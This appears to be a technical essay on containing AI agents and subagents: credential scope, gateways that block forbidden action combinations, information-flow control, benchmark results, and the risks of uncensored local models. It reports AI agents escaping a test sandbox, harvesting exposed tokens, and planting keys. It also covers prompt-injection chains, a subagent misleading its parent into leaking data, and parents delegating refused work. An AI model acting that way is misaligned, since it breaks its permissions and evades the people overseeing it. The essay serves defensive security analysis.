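Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, which scanned about 481 million transcripts of model activity for unauthorized access to other companies' real systems and found four incidents. That is one in 120 million, but most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity for such access. Only 9.2 million passed the first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access. In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

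The rates range from 39% to one in 120 million, depending largely on what the models could reach and what the researchers counted. All of them are for Claude models, so an engineer can't use them to establish premise 2 for a helper that runs on a different model.

### Credentials in the July 2026 incident

The July intrusion, whose 17,600 actions supplied the rate used in earlier examples, began inside OpenAI while the company was testing the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with some safeguards turned off. The models got out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the credentials they used came from several places.

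OpenAI had issued one of the credentials the agents used. Many workloads, each meant to be isolated, shared this credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents left messages for one another on that service without having to break in, because the credential allowed them to write there. If each workload had held its own credential, OpenAI could have given it a separate storage area and seen from the log who was writing to whom. The agents later exploited flaws in the service to obtain administrator credentials as well.

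The agents also found credentials that belonged to strangers. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and posted the tokens where the other agents could get them. The agents also used an exposed login to store files in somebody's account at another company. In May, during training, agents had already used Hugging Face tokens that other people had left on the public internet.

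Once inside Hugging Face, the agents collected the company's own credentials. They got some from the environment variables of a running program and some from a cloud metadata service, two of the six places listed at the start of this section. They also took credentials for a private network, cloud accounts and code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

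On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model found a signing key that agents from the earlier runs had left in a part of OpenAI's package service that anyone on the internal network could read. With the key, the new agents could issue themselves administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so revoking a single token would not have kept them out.

Tokens that other people have published are the hardest of these credentials to keep from a subprocess. A company can keep its own keys out of the subprocess's sandbox, but it can't remove other people's tokens from the places where they are published. It has to block the subprocess from reaching either those places or the services that accept the tokens. Short token lifetimes would help, since an expired token in a public dataset is useless, but the people who create the tokens have to set those lifetimes.

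OpenAI had blocked the test workloads from connecting directly to the internet, but the agents reached it through the shared package service, which had a connection. A network rule for the engineer's helper could fail in the same way if it allows access to an internal service that can fetch pages from anywhere.

OpenAI still considers least privilege, isolation and strong authentication vital, but concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It wants several independent controls for each security objective, and repeated testing, because ordinary changes to a system can reopen a gap. After the incident, it required these research workloads to run in micro VMs, at first with all outbound connections denied. It also removed the package service from the environment.

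Independent controls for the engineer's helper could be a virtual machine without the engineer's logins, a network rule enforced outside that machine, and short-lived tokens for both the parent and the helper. If the sales database's password got into the virtual machine by mistake, the network rule would still block the connection to the database. But if the parent's harness enforced both the isolation and the network rule, one flaw in the harness could defeat both.

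## Harm done with permitted actions

Even if the sandbox works and the helper has no credential except its grant, Premise 5 requires that the granted actions cannot do serious harm, alone or in combination. Permission to read one repository nearly meets that requirement. Many useful grants don't, because they let the helper change or send things. Without such permissions, it could only read and report.

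### One harmful edit

The engineer wants a login bug fixed, so the parent gives the helper permission to edit one file in repository 17 for 15 minutes. The helper changes the password comparison to accept any password. The code host checks the token's audience, action, repository, file and expiry time, and all are valid. The harm comes from the text of the edit, which the grant doesn't specify.

A narrower grant would not have helped, because the helper has to edit that file to fix the bug. The company can make the action less dangerous by keeping the edit on a separate branch until somebody has reviewed it, and by requiring automatic checks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE that stopped a coding agent from uploading changes until one scanner had checked every recent edit for security flaws and another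 had checked for leaked secrets. Both scanners could still miss a subtle change to a password comparison.

### Two harmless requests

The parent in the running example can query the sales database and send email. Each is an ordinary part of the engineer's work, but together they let the parent email the sales figures to a stranger.

Checking each request by itself does not catch this. The database receives a permitted query and the email service receives a message, both with valid tokens. The query does not show that an email will follow, and the message does not show where its text came from, so each service correctly accepts its request given the information it has. A gateway that handles both requests but keeps no record of the first does not catch it either.

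*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it together. The smallest example has three capabilities, and having the first two gives access to the third.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) estimates how common this is among skills, packages of instructions and code that people install in agents. A scanner checked 211,575 pairs of individually acceptable skills and flagged 22.25% for a forbidden combination, such as reading files and sending data over the network. A human audit found that only about 18.2% of the flagged patterns were real, so the true share is probably nearer 4%, which would be more than 8,000 pairs.

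### Composition closure

Muruaga's remedy in Bounded Agents is a gateway that keeps a history. The company lists pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. The gateway records every action type it has admitted so far. If H is that record and X is the list of prohibited pairs, the gateway admits an action of type t only if

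{t, h} ∉ X for every h in H

Muruaga calls this composition closure. The gateway keeps the history outside the model, so nothing the model writes can erase it.

A prohibited pair applies in either order, so an agent that has sent an outside email can't read confidential data afterwards. Some attacks avoid every listed pair by adding a step. For example, an agent can read a document, write its contents to another file, and then send an internal message. To block these attacks, the company can list an ordered sequence of three or more action types. The gateway then refuses the action that would complete the sequence, even if the agent did other things in between.

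The soundness theorem assumes that every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one particular pair of action types. If the list contains such a pair for every outcome, no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of them. To produce one, the agent would need to take both types of action in a listed pair, but when it requested the second, the gateway would find the first in the history and refuse.

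The first of the theorem's two main conditions is that the list is complete. In Muruaga's tests, each domain needed only three to nine pairs, which the company would derive from a list of outcomes to prevent. An outcome that nobody thought of has no pair, and the theorem provides no way to detect the omission.

The second condition is that the gateway admits requests one at a time. If one helper requests a database query while another requests permission to send an email, a gateway that handles them concurrently could check both against an empty history and admit both before recording either. The proof then fails because neither request was checked after the other was recorded. As with call budgets, the gateway must check and record each request in one indivisible step.

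The list also has to stay fixed during a session, although the session's declared purpose can waive a pair before the session starts. For example, if the engineer asks the parent to email this week's sales figures to a manager, the task needs both halves of the pair. Once the pair is waived, the theorem no longer rules out the parent also sending the figures to a stranger. A declared purpose cannot waive the longer sequences.

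### Two subagents with half a pair each

Data can still leak when the work is divided between helpers. Suppose helper A can only query the sales database and helper B can only send email. Neither can leak the sales figures by itself, but if A returns them to the parent and the parent includes them in its instructions to B, B can email them to a stranger.

Giving both helpers the rule against combining queries with email makes no difference if the gateway keeps a separate history for each, because B cannot query the database and so can never break the rule.

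| Request | Separate histories | One history for the session |
|---|---|---|
| A queries the sales database | Admitted | Admitted |
| B sends an email | Admitted, because B's history contains no query | Refused, because the session's history contains a query |

Bounded Agents keeps one history for the whole session, which records types of action and not what happened to the data. The gateway would therefore refuse B's email even if B had never received the figures and the email were a lunch invitation.

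The protection ends with the session. If A saves the figures to a file and B emails them in a later session, the gateway starts B's session with an empty history and allows the email. The same gap appears if a harness opens a new session for every helper, or if B is a remote agent behind another company's gateway.

### Tests that do not depend on refusal

Many tests of agent security plant a malicious instruction in a file or email and count how often the attack succeeds. A model that ignores the instruction can then make a weak gateway look effective. Muruaga's main security test avoids this by having the test program insert the attacker's call itself, after the agent's first legitimate tool call. The test uses AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tools. It is a fair test of how the gateway would handle the same call from a model that never refuses.

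The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, each run with and without the gateway. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it | Main defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain and tool | 0% in all four domains | Prohibited combinations |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% | Declared purpose |
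| Manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% | Declared purpose |

Some attacks failed even without the gateway because the benchmark checks the final result, and an inserted call sometimes ran before the agent had the necessary data.

Composition closure accounts for most of the reduction in the first row. The reductions in the other two rows come from intent binding, a separate check that compares each action with a purpose declared at the start of the session. For example, the gateway blocks an agent from deleting files if its declared purpose is to book a trip, because the task doesn't require it. The result therefore depends on how precisely someone described the task.

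A second benchmark, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases. The test fills in the agent's earlier steps and checks whether the gateway would admit the attacker's tool, so it doesn't depend on the agent refusing either. The gateway blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks but admitted 60.4% of the other 510, which do direct harm. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data stealing rose from 0% to 39.9%, which shows how much the theorem's first condition matters.

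In a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the gateway blocked 340 of 400 attacks. The other 60 used two data-export tools that were classified in the test as "write" rather than as sending data out. With the correct classification, a pair already on the list would have blocked them, so the gateway needs correct tool categories as well as a complete list.

Muruaga reports 3,154 test instances in total, but not all of them are attacks:

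| Test | Instances |
|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 |
| AgentDojo, measuring completed tasks | 949 |
| AgentDojo, with the attacker's call inserted | 609 |
| Agent Security Bench | 400 |
| Delegation chains | 99 |
| Variants of attacks that Muruaga designed | 43 |

Of the 43 variants, 24 attempted something prohibited, and the gateway blocked 23. The exception split an attack across two sessions.

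An inserted call is easier to defend against than a model that is trying to cause harm. The AgentDojo test adds the attack at one fixed point, while a hostile model could spread its attack over many steps or change its approach after each refusal. Muruaga's own attacks include some longer sequences, but no outside team tried to defeat the system.

### What the gateway missed

Of the 609 inserted attacks, 18 succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's task: 12 created a calendar event and two changed a scheduled payment. If the user has asked for a calendar event, the gateway cannot distinguish the attacker's event from the user's, because both are writes. The other four attacks deleted a file, and the list lacked the pair "read" and "delete".

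The direct-harm cases that passed in InjecAgent resemble the 14 overlaps. Each is a single action within the agent's scope, and stopping it would require checking details such as the recipient of a payment. The same is true of the edit to the login code. Most of the remaining cases are therefore permitted types of action with harmful content.

Permission to run code makes the categories much less useful. One script can query the database and send an email, but a gateway that receives only a "run script" request has no pair of actions to check. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a program that behaves like a given dangerous one. The company can avoid the need for this prediction by running the script in a sandbox whose only connections go through the gateway, so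 the gateway receives the query and the email as separate requests.

Muruaga assumes that an attacker cannot compromise the gateway, the policy engine behind it, the identity provider, the signed policy, the approval service or the log. Everything from models, documents, tools and subagents counts as untrusted. Muruaga also assumes that the attacker controls only one party, which may be a subagent, a tool server or the agent coordinating the others.

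That last assumption is optimistic if several helpers run the same model, since they may share a flaw. Muruaga argues that the soundness theorem still holds within a session when several parties are compromised, and that the remaining danger is coordination between sessions. This is right for requests that go through the gateway. But Zhou and Zhang point out that checks based on history work only for calls the monitor observes, and a compromised tool server may have its own connection to the internet.

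### Following the data

Information-flow control tracks data instead of types of action. The system labels data as, for example, confidential or untrusted, and gives the same label to anything derived from it. Before an email leaves, the gateway checks the labels on its contents. In the example with two helpers, this would stop B from emailing the sales figures but allow the lunch invitation.

Labels have to follow data through files as well as messages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) considers two agents that pass a secret through a shared file. The researchers tested 12 five-step attacks. A policy that judged each step separately missed four, while their system, which records where the contents of shared files came from, stopped all 12. The same researchers wrote both the system and the tests, and 12 attacks are too few to reliably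 estimate how often the system would stop an attack.

Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's output depend on which inputs. The cautious solution is to give everything the model writes the most restrictive label of anything it has read. An agent that reads one confidential file may then be unable to send any email for the rest of the session. In Hegelich and colleagues' tests, a crude version of this rule rejected 10 of 12 harmless workflows.

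Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how labels spread among agents. One of the worse arrangements has a parent relay every message between its helpers, because the parent picks up every label. With five helpers and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, the share of calls under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher in this arrangement than in an ideal one where helpers exchange data directly. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few helpers reduced the spread, as did using more helpers, but no arrangement prevented it.

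FORGE, the monitor that held back the coding agent's uploads, can enforce policies of either kind. It records which messages and tool results could have influenced each action, including across agents. One of its rules blocks any outside email that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. In a system of five agents that study drug safety, another rule required a supervisor's approval before an agent could query a government database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials. With it, they made none and still reached the correct answer in all 15.

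AgentCap also forbids certain combinations. In addition, it checks where a payment's recipient came from, which catches some of the single actions that composition closure misses. This check would help with the email to the manager, because the company could allow the combination but require the recipient's address to come from the engineer's request. It wouldn't catch the edit to the login code, because the helper is supposed to write that text itself.

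On AgentDojo, AgentCap reduced the rate of successful attacks from 33.2% to 0% with GPT-5.4 and from 45.6% to 5.1% with the older GPT-4o. Suresh and Gao used the same policies for both models, so some of the difference between the two results came from the models themselves. These tests planted instructions and the model could refuse them, so the 0% is weaker evidence than Muruaga's about a model that never refuses.

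### The cost in completed tasks

These checks take negligible time. Bounded Agents needed 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of its decisions on an otherwise idle laptop, not counting network delays. The larger drawback is that the gateway refuses some legitimate work.

In Muruaga's test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of task and attack, the share of completed tasks fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved the actions that needed approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused those actions. Based on the results for each domain, the share fell from about 84% to 76% and 70%, respectively. When the gateway refused the actions, the drop was largest for banking tasks, at 18.8 points, and only 4.0 points for travel tasks.

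Stricter information-flow rules can reduce task completion far more. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data. With that design alone, only four attacks succeeded in 949 runs. Adding information-flow control stopped those four but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%, mostly because the rules blocked the agent from using one tool's output as input to a more sensitive tool.

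The next table compares the systems on AgentDojo. The models, baselines and attacks differ, so small differences between rows mean little.

| System | Successful attacks, before and after | Change in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded Agents, with approvals | 75–100% to 0%, for sending data out | −8.6 points |
| AgentCap, with GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0% | −7.2 points |
| FORGE, rules for each action | 14.1% to 0.9% | −21.2 points |
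| FORGE, information-flow rules | 14.1% to 0.6% | −50.5 points |
| SPA, adding information-flow control | 0.4% to 0% | −24.0 points |

The two FORGE rows are the fairest comparison, because Palumbo and colleagues tested both policies with the same model and monitor. The looser policy checks whether the user asked for an action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. The stricter one blocks any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content. It stopped another 0.3% of attacks, but its task completion rate was 29.3 percentage points lower. For a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day, that is 293 more failures, which few companies would accept.

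*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that information-flow rules stopped all 152 attacks that had succeeded against an ordinary agent, but cut the share of banking tasks it completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. An agent called FIDES completed 52.5% under the same rules. It stores untrusted text where the main model can't read it, and a separate model answers questions about that text. These tests used GPT-4o, and the gap should be smaller with current models, which make fewer mistakes in handling the hidden text.

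*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) lets the parent start a temporary subagent to read the untrusted text. The subagent may return only values in a form fixed beforehand, such as a ticket number or one of three severity levels, and the system discards everything else the subagent read. If the company chooses to trust values in that form, the parent can continue without the untrusted label. All the agents share one log of completed actions, so discarding a subagent does not hide what it did.

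APPA allowed no attacks in 1,320 test runs and completed 64.2–91% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. With one model, it completed 88% of a set of business tasks. Completion fell to 56.5% without the temporary subagents, and to 35.0% without a feature that shows the agent how to get a refused action approved or replaced. A subagent can still return a false value in the correct form, such as "low" for a severe problem.

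Tighter limits do not always reduce the number of completed tasks. In a customer-service benchmark with detailed airline rules, FORGE raised the success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%. It returned a reason with each refused action, so the agent could correct its mistake. The limits interfere most with legitimate tasks that need the combination they forbid.

Many tasks need only one of two permissions that are dangerous together, and the easiest protection in those cases is to withhold the other. The helper that fixes the login bug needs neither the sales database nor the email account, so the company can withhold access to both. It then needs rules about combinations only for tasks that require both permissions, such as emailing the weekly figures.

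## When the subagent is an uncensored local model

Withholding the sales database and the email account from a helper works the same way whatever model the helper runs. But an uncensored local model makes premises 1 and 6 harder to rely on. It will write things that a hosted model would refuse to, some of them harmful even without any credential, and its output goes to a parent with wider permissions.

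### Why people run local models

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had to analyze a log of the attackers' actions. It first tried leading models from commercial providers, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log stayed on Hugging Face's systems throughout. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a model they can run themselves before they need one, but says this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

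GLM-5.2 has some trained refusals, so it isn't strictly uncensored, but the difference is small for security work. CAISI (2026), the US government's center for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI. Whoever runs the weights can also remove the remaining refusals, which CAISI notes is true of any self-hosted open-weight model, however well its safeguards resist hostile prompts.

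Most people choose open-weight models for ordinary reasons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists privacy, the freedom to adapt a model, and the assurance that no provider can change or withdraw it. Price is another reason. One long simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The latter two are open-weight models.

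### How capable open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail proprietary ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

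The gap in hacking ability is wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of cybersecurity tests in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, and the best proprietary models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI had earlier put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has grown since AISI's estimate.

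The engineer's laptop has far too little memory to run the largest of these models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A helper on the laptop might therefore be about a year behind the frontier, and one on a company server about three months behind. Either can write working code and a convincing summary, which is enough to put premise 6 in doubt.

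### Harms that need no credential

Premise 1 limits the containment argument to harms that a service allows only with a credential. The argument therefore doesn't cover several things an uncensored helper could do.

| Harm | Does it need a credential? | What can stop the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting code in the other 199 repositories | Yes | Keeping the engineer's tokens out of its reach |
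| Emailing the sales figures to a stranger | Yes, for both the database and the email account | The same |
| Deleting files on the laptop | No | A separate account or a virtual machine |
| Using the laptop's processor for other work | No | Limits on time and computing power |
| Using websites and servers that require no login | No | A network rule |
| Writing attack code or dangerous instructions | No | The model's refusal, or a check on its output |

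Narrow tokens don't address the last four rows. Ordinary isolation addresses three of them, but it doesn't stop the helper from writing dangerous text, because the helper's function is to write text.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that a model can write working exploits without logging in anywhere. Mozilla publishes security fixes for Firefox before the update containing them reaches users. GLM-5.3 used published fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then wrote code that exploited those flaws. A malicious page could have read files and stolen login cookies from anyone who loaded it in one of the six affected Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000, according to *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026).

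The model needed only public information and computing power, so no service had a token to check. But an attacker who used the code would collect other people's credentials. A narrow grant protects the issuing company's accounts but doesn't protect Firefox users.

The same ability threatens premise 2. If the engineer hasn't installed a published fix for the virtual machine's software, a helper that can build a browser exploit might escape and reach the engineer's tokens. A short time limit helps, because fifteen minutes of a laptop's time is worth a few cents, far less than the $1,000 that each Firefox exploit cost.

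### No provider and no key to revoke

A harness that uses a hosted model needs a key from the provider. The provider can inspect prompts, block some of them, ban the user or cancel the key. Without a working key, the subagent can't take another step.

A local model runs without a provider's key. AISI points out that a developer who releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The only remaining safeguard is the refusal training in the weights, which people can often remove easily. Sometimes they don't need to remove it. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's few refusals by repeating the request. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques never worked on safeguarded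 Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI's finding about the previous GLM version is consistent with theirs.

The engineer can still end the helper's process and delete the weights from the laptop. Revoking every token only cuts the helper off from the code host, and it can keep working with any files it has already copied.

### An email the helper never sent

Suppose the engineer does everything right with the helper. It runs an uncensored model in a virtual machine with no network connection and no token, and has only a copy of repository 17. The parent still has permission to query the sales database and send email. The sales figures can get out like this:

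1. The parent asks for a summary of the repository and a list of unfinished work.
2. The helper returns an accurate summary. At the end it adds that the release process requires this quarter's sales totals to go to an outside auditor, and gives an address.
3. The parent treats this as unfinished work and queries the sales database.
4. The parent emails the totals to the address.

The helper used no permissions, and the parent used two of its 402. Both services received valid tokens from the agent those tokens were meant for. Causing the harm required credentials, but the helper had none and its grant permitted nothing. Premises 1 to 5 therefore hold, but premise 6 is false. The helper's grant can't be narrowed further because it is already empty.

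A stranger could also have put the false instruction in the repository's documentation, where an honest subagent would find it and repeat it. The parent agent would receive the same sentence as if the subagent's model had made it up.

Surapani and colleagues draw one graph of who passed permission to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. In the example, the engineer gives permission to the parent, which passes none to the helper, but the helper's text still reaches the parent. Narrowing a grant changes only the permission graph. They want the system to check every tool call against both graphs. For an email, it would check whether the parent may send it and whether the text that prompted it is allowed to trigger an email.

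Muruaga's gateway does part of this by treating a subagent's messages as data, never as authorization. The helper's sentence therefore can't add email to the parent's scope, but in this case the scope already included email. A rule against combining database queries with outside email would have stopped step 4, but it wouldn't stop the parent from emailing a customer a security warning that the helper invented. Muruaga's design does not aim to prevent that, or more generally to make an agent choose the right action among those it is allowed.

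### How often agents act on other agents' output

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tested agents that could run commands on a computer, and every model ran a malicious command when another agent asked for it. Those models are now old, and the request came from a peer agent, not a subagent.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), Paul and Nandy measured which defenses help. They built a system of six agents that analyzes financial documents and tried 14 kinds of attack on it, 50 times each. Four of the 14 kinds passed instructions from one agent to another.

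| Defense, in addition to warnings in the agents' instructions | Success of attacks through messages between agents |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | 31% |
| Filtering of messages for instructions | 31% |
| Monitoring for unusual communication | 24% |
| Signed messages with a record of their origin | 2.8% |
| All four | 1.2% |

Limiting each agent's tools stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside the agent's role, but it did nothing to stop one agent from misleading another. The same happened in the example, where the limits on the helper worked but the parent sent the email.

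Paul and Nandy's result on signing probably doesn't carry over to a hostile helper, because they assumed that the attacker controls some of the content the agents read but not the agents themselves. A signature can expose a message forged to look as if it came from another agent. But the engineer's helper would sign its own summary, including the false instruction, and the signature would be valid.

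The 31% is also likely too high for current systems. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, and reported the worst model's result for each kind of attack.

In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol coordinated several subagents, one of which pursued the attack's goal. Over three sessions, the user had the agents write a harmless rule into a memory file, then had them widen it to skip permission checks on system folders, and finally asked for the file that holds the machine's password data. The coordinator refused to read that file, but the widened rule was still in memory afterward. In the running example, a parent that declines to send the email might still save the helper's "release process" in its notes, and a later session could follow it.

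Agents can also pass such text on. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which a subagent with few permissions sends instructions up to more trusted agents. One study it covers found that the fields of a structured reply can hold instructions in plain language. Requiring a subagent to answer in a fixed format therefore achieves little if the format includes a free-text field, such as "notes".

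### Choosing a helper because it won't refuse

In the email example, the parent agent had no harmful goal. But a parent might also deliberately use a local model to do part of a job that its own model has refused.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt studied an early form of this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Many harmful tasks have a difficult part that looks innocent and an easy part that doesn't. The researchers gave the difficult part to a leading model, which could do it without breaking its rules, and the easy part to a weaker model that rarely refused. One pair produced working programs with a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither model succeeded in more than about 3% alone.

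Back then, the strong model supplied skill that the weak one lacked. Open-weight models are now about three months behind, so a user who wants harmful code can often get it from a local model alone. In the running example, the parent instead supplies its permissions, because its harness can send the local model's requests with the parent's own token.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how being able to delegate affects a model's refusals. It gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first directly and then as a parent with a subagent running the same model.

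| Model | Refused when asked directly | Refused as parent | Fully complied when asked directly | Subagent fully carried out the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59% | 71% | 20% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 24% | 29% | 22% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 35% | 24% | 29% |
| Qwen3-Max | 57% | 18% | 14% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 10% | 31% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 55% | 57% | 24% | 20% |

Three of the six models refused less often when they had a subagent. (The paper's text says four, but its figures show three.) For four of the six, the harmful task was more likely to get done. The researchers attribute this to the delegation itself, but the figures only partly support that, because the parents' instructions also pressured them to finish. Each of the 49 tasks moves a percentage by two points, so the small differences for Gemini and Kimi mean little, but the increases for Qwen and DeepSeek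 are too large to dismiss.

GPT-5's results are the most worrying for a company that trusts its parent agent. When GPT-5 was the parent, it passed on a task with the harmful intent intact only 2% of the time and usually rewrote the task to remove that intent. Its subagents still carried out 37% of the tasks in full, so the rewriting often failed.

When the subagents also had tools, all six parent models refused less often. Claude's refusal rate fell from 71% to 33%, yet its subagents made no malicious tool calls. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the subagents themselves, which refused 65% of the tasks. An uncensored subagent would remove this second safeguard, leaving only the parent's rewriting.

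Instructions about responsibility are not a reliable fix. When the researchers told models that their delegations were traceable, DeepSeek's harmful delegations fell from 65% to 6%, but the share of tasks that GPT-5's subagents fully completed rose from 37% to 53%.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "unsanctioned delegation" for a parent agent delegating in ways its user didn't authorize, such as giving a subagent broader access than the parent had. A parent that sends refused work to an uncensored subagent may give it almost no access, so the delegation passes every check on how much access was granted. But the user still never authorized the choice of model. Hugging Face also turned to an open-weight model after hosted ones refused, but the people responsible for the investigation made that decision and knew why.

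### What limits on the parent do

The two cases need different controls, although a narrower grant for the parent helps with both.

| Control | The helper misleads the parent | The parent picks the helper to get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower grant for the parent | Limits what a false summary can cause | Limits what the two can do with credentials, but not what they can write |
| No email or write tools while the parent uses the summary | Works if the harness also deletes the summary afterward | Works only if the parent can't restore the tools itself |
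| A fixed set of answers from the helper | Keeps false instructions out | Fails if the parent can start another helper without that limit |
| The engineer's approval for each email | Works if the engineer checks the reason | The same for email, but harmful text needs no approval |
| No access to local models | Prevents this case only if the hosted replacement is honest | Blocks the direct route |

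If the parent's grant for the task covers only reading the ten repositories of the engineer's team, the email example fails at step 3, because the parent can't query the sales database. This limit works even if the parent accepts the whole summary as true. It also works if the parent is trying to get round a refusal, because a helper without credentials gives it no extra permissions at any service that requires a login.

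Limiting the parent's tokens does not prevent harms that need no credential. Preventing those requires controlling whether the parent can start a local model or connect to one. A harness could permit only listed programs and block the address where a local model server listens. A parent that may run any command can get around this by downloading weights from an open website, so its network access must be restricted too. Asking for proof of which model is running helps only where the company controls the whole machine.

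Training affects how often either case arises. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) gave agents access to an action that their permissions allowed but their assigned task did not. In one version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5 took the action in 9 of 10 runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never took it in 100 runs across all versions, even though breaking the rule would have been advantageous. However, each of these newer models had only 10 runs in that version, and ten clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. An engineer could reasonably prefer one of the newer models as the parent, but an uncensored subagent's permissions should not depend on the hope that it will behave as those models did.

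### Where containment works

Suppose the engineer has 500 bug reports to sort, some containing attack code that a hosted model would refuse to read. A local model runs in a virtual machine with no network access, no credentials and a time limit. For each report it may return "low", "medium" or "high", and the harness discards anything else.

The engineer can now check premise 6 by hand, by looking at what the parent will do after each of the three possible answers. If "low" moves a report down a list that a person reads anyway, and the other two move it up, then no answer leads to a leaked sales figure or an overwritten repository, whatever the model's weights contain.

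Harms that need no credentials also shrink. The helper can delete only the virtual machine's own files, and it can't reach a website. It can write attack code inside the machine but has almost no way to get it out. Each reply is one of three possible answers and carries about 1.6 bits, so sending out a two-kilobyte program would take about 10,000 replies and a parent agent that pieces them together.

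This arrangement keeps any customer passwords in the bug reports inside the company, which a hosted model would not do even if its refusals were perfect. Hugging Face found the same advantage when it used a local model on its attack log. The engineer still has to accept wrong answers and the chance of a flaw in the virtual machine. A helper that marks a severe bug "low" can delay its repair, so a person should also read a sample of the reports marked "low".

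### Where containment fails

Most people who run a capable model want a summary, a plan or a piece of code rather than a single word. If the engineer asks the same helper to repair one of the bugs, it returns a patch, which is useful only if the parent applies it to the repository. The harness can check that the patch is valid code and touches only one file, but it can't list every possible patch and decide which are safe.

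Premise 6 then depends on someone noticing a flaw written by a model that may be only months behind the best models. Review and automatic tests lower the risk and are worth having for a trusted model's patches too, but the engineer is again judging the helper's work.

The argument doesn't cover cases where the text itself is the harm. If a user wants attack code and the harness delivers it, the code can hurt somebody else even when every premise about grants and services holds. Isolation doesn't help, because the user takes the output out of the sandbox. With a hosted model, refusals and the provider's monitoring give other people some protection from this. An uncensored local model has neither, and a company that limits the model's credentials protects only its own accounts.
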